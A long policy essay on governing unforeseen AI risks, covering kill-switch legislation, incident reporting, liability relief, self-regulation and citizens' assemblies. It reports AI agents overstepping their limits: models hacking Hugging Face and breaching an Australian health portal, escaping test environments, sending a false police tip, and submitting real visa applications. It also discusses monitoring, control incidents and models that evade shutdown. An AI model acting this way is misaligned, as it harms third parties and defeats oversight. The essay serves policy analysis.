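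Testing a system in isolation can also miss failures that appear only when several systems interact. Gardhouse and colleagues cite German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms colluded, raising margins at customers' expense.

### Slow rules and rare disasters

Regulators also need years to write a rule, which is half of Collingridge's dilemma. The Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and lawmakers added general-purpose AI only late in the negotiations. The high-risk duties will start to apply more than six and a half years after the proposal. A major reason for the latest delay was that the technical standards telling companies how to comply were not ready. Faster drafting would have helped only a little, because in 2021 nobody knew enough about today's AI agents to write good rules for them.

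Regulation based on past accidents works poorly for rare disasters. A hazard that kills 10,000 people once a century on average causes 100 deaths a year over the long run, but about nine decades in ten would pass without any. A regulator who ranks hazards by recent deaths would usually put it below one that kills five people every year.

A "black swan", in the writer Nassim Taleb's phrase, is an extreme event that is hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), Kolt argues that AI companies won't prevent such events on their own, because they are racing one another and most of the harm would fall on the rest of society. Kolt found that the regulatory proposals of the time neglected general-purpose systems, the spread of AI to people who would misuse it, and damage to social and political institutions.

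The EU has since filled part of that gap with separate rules for general-purpose models. Kolt's proposals are still useful because they address how to regulate when the next disaster is unknown. They include anticipating large-scale harm, testing new kinds of regulation, and choosing approaches that can expand quickly. Kolt also proposes that governments use several different approaches at once, as an investor spreads money over shares that are unlikely to fall together.

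Using several approaches at once is the strongest of these ideas, because a government can do it without knowing which approach will fail. Kolt also proposes giving the worst outcomes extra weight in cost-benefit analysis. This has the same problem as maximin, since nobody can confidently identify the worst outcome of an open-ended risk.

### Safety margins and separate barriers

Engineers who can't predict a load exactly leave a safety margin. A cable that has to carry one tonne might be strong enough for ten. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary guide to the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, applies the same idea to the most capable ones. Developers that follow the code must allow for uncertainty, later improvements in the model and the limits of their own assessment when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. A developer might therefore add safeguards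 as a model approaches a dangerous level of skill.

The code also comes closer than most rules to covering risks that nobody has listed yet. Developers must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also use open-ended tests to look for other risks that arise from what the model can do. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, 24 companies have signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta has refused. The code leaves signatories considerable freedom to decide which safeguards are appropriate.

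A safety margin protects against misjudging a known quantity, but much less against a different kind of danger. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge could withstand a strong wind pushing against it, but that strength didn't save it from twisting.

Separate barriers suit unknown dangers better than rules written for known hazards, because a barrier can stop something nobody predicted. A developer testing an AI agent could cut it off from the internet, give it no real passwords and have a separate team watch what it does. If each barrier fails one time in ten, and they fail independently, all three fail one time in 1,000.

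The weak point is the assumption that the failures are independent. If there is also a 2% chance that a single fault, such as an error in shared software, disables all three, the chance that all three fail rises to about 2.1%, or 21 times as high. AI agents also make many attempts. If 1,200 of them, roughly the number involved in July 2026, each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one succeeded. The chance could be higher if they shared what they learned.

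### Watching systems after release

A drug trial with 3,000 patients will probably miss a side effect that strikes one person in 10,000. Drug regulators therefore keep collecting reports after a medicine goes on sale. The same approach suits AI, because people can notice something odd even if nobody thought to test for it.

AI developers and regulators still monitor systems badly after release. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which found that testing before release had become sophisticated while monitoring afterwards remained underdeveloped. People in the field also lack a shared vocabulary for this monitoring. The report divides it into six kinds, including monitoring of security, how people interact with the system, and large-scale effects. These need different experts, so a company that is good at one may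 be poor at another.

The information is also split between deployers, who see how people use a system, and developers, who know more about the model. The AI Act requires monitoring of high-risk systems after they go on the market, but a duty that starts then can start too late. OpenAI's models, for example, attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

### Thresholds and review dates

A threshold is a level at which extra duties begin. Some thresholds depend on a model's size or cost, others on what it can do, and others on the harm it has caused. They let a government leave most companies alone while preparing for the dangerous cases. A threshold based on harm, such as ten deaths, does not require a list of possible causes, but it takes effect only after the harm has occurred.

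Training cost is easy to measure but is only a rough guide to danger. If the cost of training a model to a given level of ability halved every year, a model that costs $100 million today would cost $12.5 million in three years. A rule that applied only to models costing at least $100 million would then not cover equally capable new ones. A threshold based on ability avoids this problem, but someone must name the ability in advance, and the test for it may be subject to the measurement trap.

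Rules therefore need a mandatory review date. Gasser and colleagues propose that every major framework for testing AI should expire unless an independent review finds that it still works. Reviewers would look for signs of decay, such as scores that suddenly reach the maximum or keep rising while real-world results do not improve. They would also compare evaluators with different incentives, so that no single company or agency could approve its own test.

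A useful rule with an expiry date can lapse while legislators are busy with something else. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share data about cyberattacks. Its original term ended in 2025. In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* that a stopgap extension would run out the following month, and that 35 industry groups were pressing Congress to renew the protection. It seems better to set a review date for a safeguard and keep the rule in force until somebody decides to change it.

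The AI system itself can also have review dates. Under US guidance on medical devices that use AI, a manufacturer can describe in advance how it will modify the device after release and how it will check each change. This works well for planned updates, but a manufacturer can't file a plan for behaviour it doesn't expect.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

If every other safeguard fails, someone may have to turn the system off. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to slow down or shut off a dangerous model, after consulting the director of national intelligence and the commerce secretary, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

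The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, and generally to models developed with at least $100 million worth of computing power. These companies would have to build the technical means to shut a model down, and could face fines of up to $20 million a day. Possible grounds for an order include a model that hides its abilities or evades shutdown, a loss of control, at least ten deaths, and at least $100 million in economic damage.

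Gardhouse and colleagues object that kill switches require people to specify the triggering events in advance, which is often impossible with AI agents. This is a good objection to an automatic switch, but it is weaker against the bill mandating kill switches for AI models, because an official would make the decision and some of the grounds refer to the amount of harm, whatever its cause. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* reports that the bill also calls for a graduated response, so officials would have options short of a full shutdown.

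Timing is a bigger problem. OpenAI didn't connect the attack on Hugging Face with its own models until a week after the attack ended, so an official with full power to stop the models would have had no reason to use it during the attack. The bill's requirements to report incidents and preserve evidence might therefore do more good than the switch.

Shutting down a model doesn't reverse what it has already done. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, and there may be none once an AI agent has sent money or published private data. Shutting it down also doesn't stop copies that other people run on their own computers. If hospitals or banks depend on the model, turning it off could cause harm, so an official might hesitate for too long. Regular practice shutdowns would help, since customers would have to arrange a backup.

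### What an incident report can do

When one company reports an incident it didn't expect, every other company can learn about the hazard. This makes reporting especially valuable for open-ended risks, provided the reports arrive in time.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A public warning in June could have alerted other organisations several weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

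Companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Police criticised the delay of about two months, but most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. Better monitoring could have shortened the delay by weeks, compared with only days for a rule that would have required a report within 24 hours of discovery.

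Governments also have to decide what counts as an incident. In another case from Hoefer, Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems, so this was not a cyberattack in the usual sense.

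In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance that covers such cases. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. It does not count if an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving, because the cause and the remedy are different. The definition is useful for an open-ended risk because it covers any crossing of a boundary, whatever the agent does next.

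The guidance also covers near-misses, events that could easily have become control incidents. If a fault causes 100 near-misses for every accident, investigators who see only accidents must wait 100 times as long for the same number of cases. But near-misses are easy to overlook, and a government that receives thousands of trivial reports may miss the few that matter.

A useful report needs more than a brief description. The three agencies recommend keeping logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstructing what the AI agents did, finding the underlying cause and strengthening the safeguards before restarting the system. Companies can't do all this in a day, so staged deadlines make sense. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, lists the deadlines that took effect under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act on 11 September. For security flaws that attackers are already exploiting,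 companies have 24 hours to give an early warning, 72 hours to submit a fuller notification and 14 days to submit a final report.

Staged deadlines would also help with a weakness in the AI Act. Its duty to report a serious incident depends on a causal link to the AI system. As Gardhouse and colleagues note, this link can be hard to establish when the harm came from a model, several tools and another company's software acting together. An early warning lets a company report an incident before it knows the cause.

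People cannot learn about a disaster from incident reports if no incidents come before it. Reports are most useful when small failures resemble large ones, and nobody knows whether this holds for the most extreme AI risks.

### Candour and punishment

A frank report includes what failed, when the company found out and which precautions were missing. Other developers need this information, but as Hoefer points out, so do prosecutors and plaintiffs. The US government's approach to this problem changed within a few weeks in the autumn of 2026.

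In October the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. Its leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting. According to Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, the administration was then embracing legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety.

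By mid-November the task force was reportedly recommending the opposite. 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, says that task force officials urged agencies to cap regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents. The officials reportedly feared that the old enforcement standards were discouraging companies from sharing information. This account comes from one anonymous official describing a closed meeting.

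In a related memo dated 7 December, the White House told agencies to review their policies on cybersecurity incidents and "encourage voluntary and proactive information sharing", as quoted by Geller (2026) in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*. Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*, reports that agencies have 12 months to do this and should propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can bring. Companies would still have to fix the flaws they report.

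Easing liability can give companies a reason to report incidents. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company discovers its AI agent has broken into a stranger's computer, and the fine is $10 million. If it says nothing, there is a 20% chance that somebody will find out. Silence therefore costs $2 million on average, while reporting costs $10 million. To make reporting cheaper than silence, the government could cut the fine for companies that report to less than $2 million, or raise the fine for concealment above $50 million. It could also increase the chance of discovery.

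If companies paid nothing for incidents they reported, they would have less reason to prevent them. A sensible compromise is to reduce the penalty for companies that report promptly and fully, still require them to repair the damage, and punish concealment severely.

Aviation has long experience with this compromise. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington struck a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the approach in a similar way and narrowly avoided the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

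The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a confidential reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally waives fines and suspensions for pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days, but not if it involved a crime or an accident. A separate FAA programme for companies is closer to the December memo. An airline can usually avoid a fine if it reports its unintentional violation before the FAA finds out, stops it at once and fixes the cause.

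AI developers can't copy all of this. A report about an AI agent that filed visa applications would be hard to keep anonymous because only a few companies train leading models, whereas thousands of pilots might have misread the same chart. Developers also have less reason to report, since their reports mostly help strangers and competitors, while a pilot who reports a confusing approach may have to fly it again. Confidential reporting in aviation works alongside compulsory accident reports and independent investigations, so an airline can't use it to hide a crash. A purely voluntary scheme for AI would lack that protection.

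The December memo may also leave out some of the most informative cases. Its quoted wording concerns cybersecurity, so it would clearly cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but it might not cover the visa applications, where an AI agent went beyond its task without breaching anyone's security. If agencies want to hear about unfamiliar failures, they should extend the relief to near-misses and control incidents.

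Agencies can also waive only their own penalties, so a victim could still sue and might use the company's report as evidence. American aviation law partly addresses this problem. The families of people who die in a crash can sue the airline, but they can't use the conclusions of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, as evidence in court.

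## Who should have the power to govern these risks?

American air safety works partly because responsibility is divided. Airlines run their own safety programmes, the FAA writes and enforces the rules, and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and can criticise both. AI has no settled division like this. In the autumn of 2026, developers, the White House, members of Congress and the United Nations were backing quite different arrangements.

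### Five tests for a governing body

Five questions help in judging who should govern AI risks:

- Does the body know the systems well enough to notice new behaviour early?
- Can it compel an unwilling developer to stop, make changes or hand over information?
- Is it independent enough to rule against a developer without losing money, staff or political support?
- Do its decisions hold across borders, wherever people train and use the models?
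- Does it have a mandate from the people exposed to the risk, and can they withdraw it?

Open-ended risks make the knowledge test harder to pass. A regulator of lead paint can learn most of what it needs from published research, but the evidence about a new AI model is mostly in its developer's test results and logs.

The worst conflict among the tests is between knowledge and independence. The people who know most about a model are the staff who built it, and their pay depends on the company's success. A government can hire those people, rely on the company's documents or let the company check itself, but each option makes it somewhat less independent. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft better than FAA officials did. Those officials did not fully understand a new piece of flight-control software that contributed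 to two crashes, which killed 346 people.

Power and independence can conflict too, since a government strong enough to control an industry often wants that industry to succeed. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress separated the two jobs in 1974. Global reach conflicts with a democratic mandate, because voters can remove their own government but have little control over a global body.

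Funding and legal access can ease these conflicts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every American nuclear power plant and limits how long each one stays, so they get to know the plant without becoming too close to its staff. Nobody has yet funded anything similar for AI.

The table gives a rough judgement of each candidate as of December 2026.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Power to compel | Independence | Reach | Mandate |
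|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Strong | Only over themselves | Weak | Wide, but only for their own models | Weak |
| US federal government | Moderate | Strong in principle, mostly unused | Mixed | Partial | From American voters |
| US states | Limited | Strong over companies that do business there | Fairly strong | Partial | From each state's voters |
| International bodies | Limited | Very weak | Mixed | Wide on paper | Indirect |
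| Citizens' assemblies | Weak at first | None of their own | Strong | Usually one country | Partial |

### Companies governing themselves

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to publish voluntary safety frameworks. A typical framework names a few severe risks and sets a threshold for each, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. The company tests its models against these thresholds and promises stronger safeguards for any model that reaches one, such as blocking dangerous requests and protecting the model's weights from theft. In Seoul the companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

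The frameworks draw on knowledge that only developers have, and a company can update its framework in weeks. But the company also chooses the thresholds, runs the tests, decides whether a model has passed and can rewrite the framework when it becomes inconvenient.

In its 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause unilaterally, and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also promised regular public reports on the risks of its models. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. It also said that it was often unclear from tests whether a model had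 reached a threshold, and that governments had been slow to act.

The argument about competitors has some force. If Anthropic paused for six months and nobody else did, a less careful company might develop the same dangerous abilities at about the same time. But every developer can make this argument, and if they all accept it, none of them will stop. It also excuses a company from its promise to pause when pausing would set it back, which is when the promise matters. Anthropic's reasoning supports a rule that binds all developers at once, which no company can impose.

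On 18 November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the February decision. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker signed the statement, and the organisers counted over 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. This range makes the statement good evidence of distrust, but people with such different aims are unlikely to agree on who should govern AI instead.

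Other developers have the same conflict of interest. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, some people at OpenAI knew enough to worry but had no power to overrule the executives. Basu also describes a leaked share prospectus in which Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

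Companies have the weakest mandate to govern these risks. Customers can leave a developer they distrust, but Hugging Face could not opt out of OpenAI's test. OpenAI seems to accept the general point. In June its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told Fortune (2026) that safety frameworks should continue to be developed "through democratic institutions", with expert advice.

### The White House and the developers

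The US government has relied mainly on voluntary cooperation from AI developers. In June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the government asks developers for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

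On 29 September Trump signed another order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Its main effect is on vocabulary. Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that it makes "super intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed the same day, matters more. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should establish:

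- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that the company acts on them.

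These layers fit the failures of 2026 quite well. By then Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models got outside their test environments. At OpenAI, a board committee that heard directly from the monitoring staff might have acted on the early signs that AI agents were communicating.

This arrangement is weak because each company appoints and pays its own auditor. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, about half of it for consulting and other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies and barred those auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. No such board inspects AI auditors, who will also have few control standards to audit against at first. The six companies are due to hire auditors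 by 31 December 2026, but the deadlines for the standards fall in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

The Accord does not force companies to keep these dates. Semafor's account of the meeting that set them, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the Accord "nonbinding", and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that it carries no penalties for missing them. Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", and the text leaves room for later laws. The Accord may also have slightly more legal force than it seems to, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and has often done so when companies broke their own privacy policies. It's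 unclear whether the FTC would treat a broken promise in the Accord the same way.

The FTC's chairman and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, lead the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. Its members include the vice president, the defense secretary and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). They have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and to determine the federal government's responsibility. The Force had adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) and promptly told developers to disclose incidents. Its report should arrive in February 2027, more than four months after the Accord left most of the work to the companies.

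The Force's members have more power than any other group considered here, if they choose to use it, but they may disagree about how. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes the Cabinet factions they must reconcile as "fiercely divided". One of the Force's aims is to prevent overregulation, according to *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (AFP, 2026). *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president has also praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

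### An industry regulator and a small testing centre

According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may let the developers set up a self-regulatory organisation, a body through which an industry writes and enforces its own rules. Clayton knows the model well because he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees a self-regulatory organisation called FINRA. American brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and the SEC must approve most of its rules.

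A body like this could combine the developers' knowledge with some power to compel. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can work, but that safety and public trust also require the government and others to take part. FINRA's example supports this view, because its power depends on laws and on an agency that can overrule it. But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so most of them have little say over their own punishment. In an organisation of six AI companies, each member would make up a sixth of the body that disciplines it, and some members are also one another's customers. The organisation also couldn't discipline developers who stayed outside, unless Congress made them join.

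The government needs its own experts to check what developers tell it. Most of this work falls to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department that assesses new models. In November, the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reported that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relies on two anonymous former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about it. The story fits an earlier report by The Information, cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House.

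Critics fear that political staff might soften CAISSI's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press. It also has no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned a few months later.

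The more serious problem seems to be that CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. A testing centre can answer to a president and still be useful if outsiders can read its results and compare them with what officials say. Without publication, they can't tell whether a finding was changed before it reached the White House. Congress asked in August why the reports had stopped. At very little cost, it could require CAISSI to publish them, with dangerous details left out, and give the director a fixed term.

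### One national rule or many state experiments

While the federal government relies on voluntary promises, some states have passed binding laws. A draft bill in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would preempt state AI laws for three years, meaning that federal law would override state laws on the same subject. The White House has long wanted a measure like this. Its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) says that varying state laws create an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime", and that Trump signed an order against such a regime in December 2025. But a president can't cancel state laws by executive order, so lasting preemption needs Congress or the courts. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

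The best argument for one national rule is that one state's rules can affect the whole country. A developer trains one model for every state and can't easily train a different one for each. If California requires a safety measure during training, people in Texas get a model built to California's rules, although they never voted for California's legislators. A national law would give everyone in the country a say. Specialists who can evaluate advanced models are also scarce, and fifty state agencies would have to compete for them.

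The argument for letting many governments try different rules is that nobody yet knows which ones work. In 1932 the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a single state could try new social and economic policies "without risk to the rest of the country". California did this in 2002 by requiring companies to tell people when their personal data was stolen. Every other state had followed by 2018, and Congress still has not passed a general law on the subject. This history also supports the argument for a single national rule, since a company that loses customer data now has to deal with fifty versions.

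Brandeis's argument works for some AI rules but not for others. States can try different rules for incident reporting, audits or whistleblower protections, because people can soon see whether companies comply and whether anyone learns from the results. But states can't compare how well their laws prevent a rare catastrophe. A state with weak rules might go for decades without one, and one that did occur might well spread beyond that state.

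Three years is a long time to pause state AI laws. A pause that began three years before the Hugging Face incident, when ChatGPT was about seven months old, would have covered nearly everything people have since learned about AI agents. Much also depends on what replaces the state laws. If Congress passed binding duties at least as useful as California's, the country would lose some variety in its rules but gain wider coverage. If the Accord replaced them, the country would lose its only binding rules for developers of advanced models and get promises from six companies.

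US law on car pollution suggests a compromise between federal and state control. Congress barred states from setting their own emissions standards for new cars, but allowed California to apply for an exemption and later let other states copy California's standards. Carmakers therefore faced at most two sets of rules. A similar law for AI would let one state seriously test its own rules, but only if the federal government was willing to grant the exemption.

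### Reaching across borders

OpenAI's models breached an Australian government portal in June, and Australians can't vote in American elections. Countries can protect themselves to some extent without a treaty. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission fine foreign developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover if they sell in Europe and break its rules. Small countries have less leverage than a market as big as the EU, and no country has much over a developer that doesn't want to sell there.

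On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The call is not binding, and Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading. The UN also lacks its own knowledge of AI. The 40-member scientific panel on AI that it set up in 2025 can't require developers to show it anything.

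Two weeks earlier, on 9 November, a smaller group of six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. But The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the document sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta had signed the White House Accord six weeks before, so they were willing to make voluntary promises, at least to their own government.

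The shared alerts could still be valuable, because a warning helps every company that receives it, even if China and Google never join. A limit on dangerous development needs wider participation, since a single country that stays out can undo much of its effect. Alerts are therefore a sensible place to begin, but their success would be weak evidence that countries could agree on limits.

Other fields have stronger agreements. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and restricted trade in them with countries that stayed out. Scientific panels report regularly, and a large majority of members can tighten the limits on a listed chemical for everyone without negotiating a new treaty. A similar procedure would suit AI, because no treaty written now could list all the dangers. But adding a new chemical to the Protocol requires countries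 to ratify the change, and AI's problem is mostly new dangers. A chemical factory is also easier to find than a copied file of model weights. An AI treaty might have to track the specialised chips used for training instead, which would miss models already trained.

An international body would also have an indirect mandate, because its members would be governments, some of them unelected. The governments with the most powerful AI companies would have the most reason to protect those companies.

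### What can the public decide?

A citizens' assembly is meant to help the public decide technical questions like these, which many people initially doubt it can do. The organizers choose ordinary people at random, give them time and expert advice, and ask them for recommendations. In 2017 South Korea used a similar process to decide whether to finish two half-built nuclear reactors. For about a month, 471 people studied the arguments and questioned experts from both sides. Of these, 59.5% wanted to finish the reactors, though a smaller majority also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in future. President Moon Jae-in had promised to cancel the reactors but accepted the result.

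The participants had to weigh safety, electricity prices and the money already spent, which did not require them to calculate how a reactor might fail. In weighing these, a physicist's values count no more than a shopkeeper's. AI requires similar judgments. To apply the threshold rule, for instance, someone has to decide how much worse it is to miss a real danger than to impose a needless measure. Experts can estimate what society would lose by adopting a measure, but their expertise can't determine how many jobs or new medicines are worth giving up to make a disaster less likely.

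The comparison fails in one respect, because the Koreans could study decades of reactor accidents, while people considering an open-ended risk can't be told everything they would be accepting. If an assembly approved "testing AI agents that can attack software", it would be hard to say that its members had consented to an attack on Hugging Face. A vote on a risk therefore gives a weaker mandate when nobody can describe the risk.

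Citizens can do better with questions about procedure, which need no complete list:

- Who has to hear about a dangerous test before it starts?
- Who may stop it, and who has to prove that it can safely resume?
- Which mistakes are so hard to reverse that a developer should need permission first?
- Who gets the benefits, and who pays if the test goes wrong?

Assemblies have their own weaknesses. The organisers choose the experts and the wording of the question, so they could steer the answer. A random group of 100 people has about a 60% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 0.5% of the population, even if that group faces the greatest risk. People outside the assembly never agreed to let its members decide for them. A referendum gives everyone a vote, but most voters have little reason to spend a month studying the question. Ireland used both to decide on abortion. An assembly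 of 99 citizens heard evidence and made recommendations, a parliamentary committee examined them, and the country voted in a referendum in 2018.

This took more than a year, so it suits lasting questions about who has authority rather than decisions about the next model. Elections are also an imprecise way to settle such questions, because a vote for a candidate also covers taxes, schools and many other issues. The most practical role for an assembly may be to set standards that a regulator must either apply or publicly justify rejecting.

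### Should one body decide, or many?

The strongest case for concentrated authority starts with the risk that just one careless developer will release a dangerous model. Suppose ten developers each consider releasing the same kind of dangerous model, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them releases it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the "unilateralist's curse" in 2016. Greater care by developers reduces the risk but can't remove it, whereas a single body with authority over all ten can block every release. Such a body can also bring scarce experts together and act quickly in an emergency, and the public knows whom to blame if it fails.

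But a single body's mistakes would apply everywhere. It would have one set of advisers and one list of dangers, which is a particular weakness when the next danger may be on nobody's list. Companies that want to influence policy would need to win over only one institution. A government could also use the power to decide who may build advanced AI to help its friends or silence its critics. A body strong enough to stop every dangerous project might be hard for anyone else to restrain.

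Spreading authority over many bodies avoids some of this, but the result depends heavily on how they share the decision. Suppose three bodies review each project. Each would stop 70% of dangerous projects and wrongly stop 10% of safe ones, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous projects stopped | Safe projects stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides alone | 70% | 10% |
| Any one of the three can stop a project | 97% | 27% |
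| Two of the three must agree to stop it | 78% | 3% |
| All three must agree to stop it | 34% | 0.1% |

Requiring two of the three bodies to agree before stopping a project catches more dangers and stops fewer safe projects than relying on one body. Letting any one of them stop a project catches nearly every danger but also stops more than a quarter of the safe projects. That would be a serious loss if the projects were banned permanently, but a much smaller one if they were delayed for two weeks.

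This suggests giving several bodies, such as a state regulator or a foreign government's testing institute, the power to each demand information and trigger a short pause. One national authority would then decide whether the project could continue, and a court could review its decision. Many people would be looking for unfamiliar dangers, but a developer would still get a single answer. No such authority exists across borders, so for now countries could share warnings but would each make their own final decisions.

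The three bodies, like separate technical barriers, add much less protection if they share a weakness. If they all rely on the same report from the developer, they will all miss any danger it omits. At least one of them therefore needs its own staff and direct access to the models. A testing centre with $10 million a year can hardly provide that for a whole industry.

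## Is anyone to blame for a harm that nobody foresaw?

However governments divide up authority over AI, some harms will go unnoticed until they happen, and people will ask who is to blame. To blame someone is to hold that they deserve criticism or resentment for what happened, not just that they caused it or should pay for it. Some philosophers think that when an AI system does something nobody predicted, no person may deserve blame, even though the harm looks like somebody's fault. They call this a responsibility gap.

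### Control and knowledge

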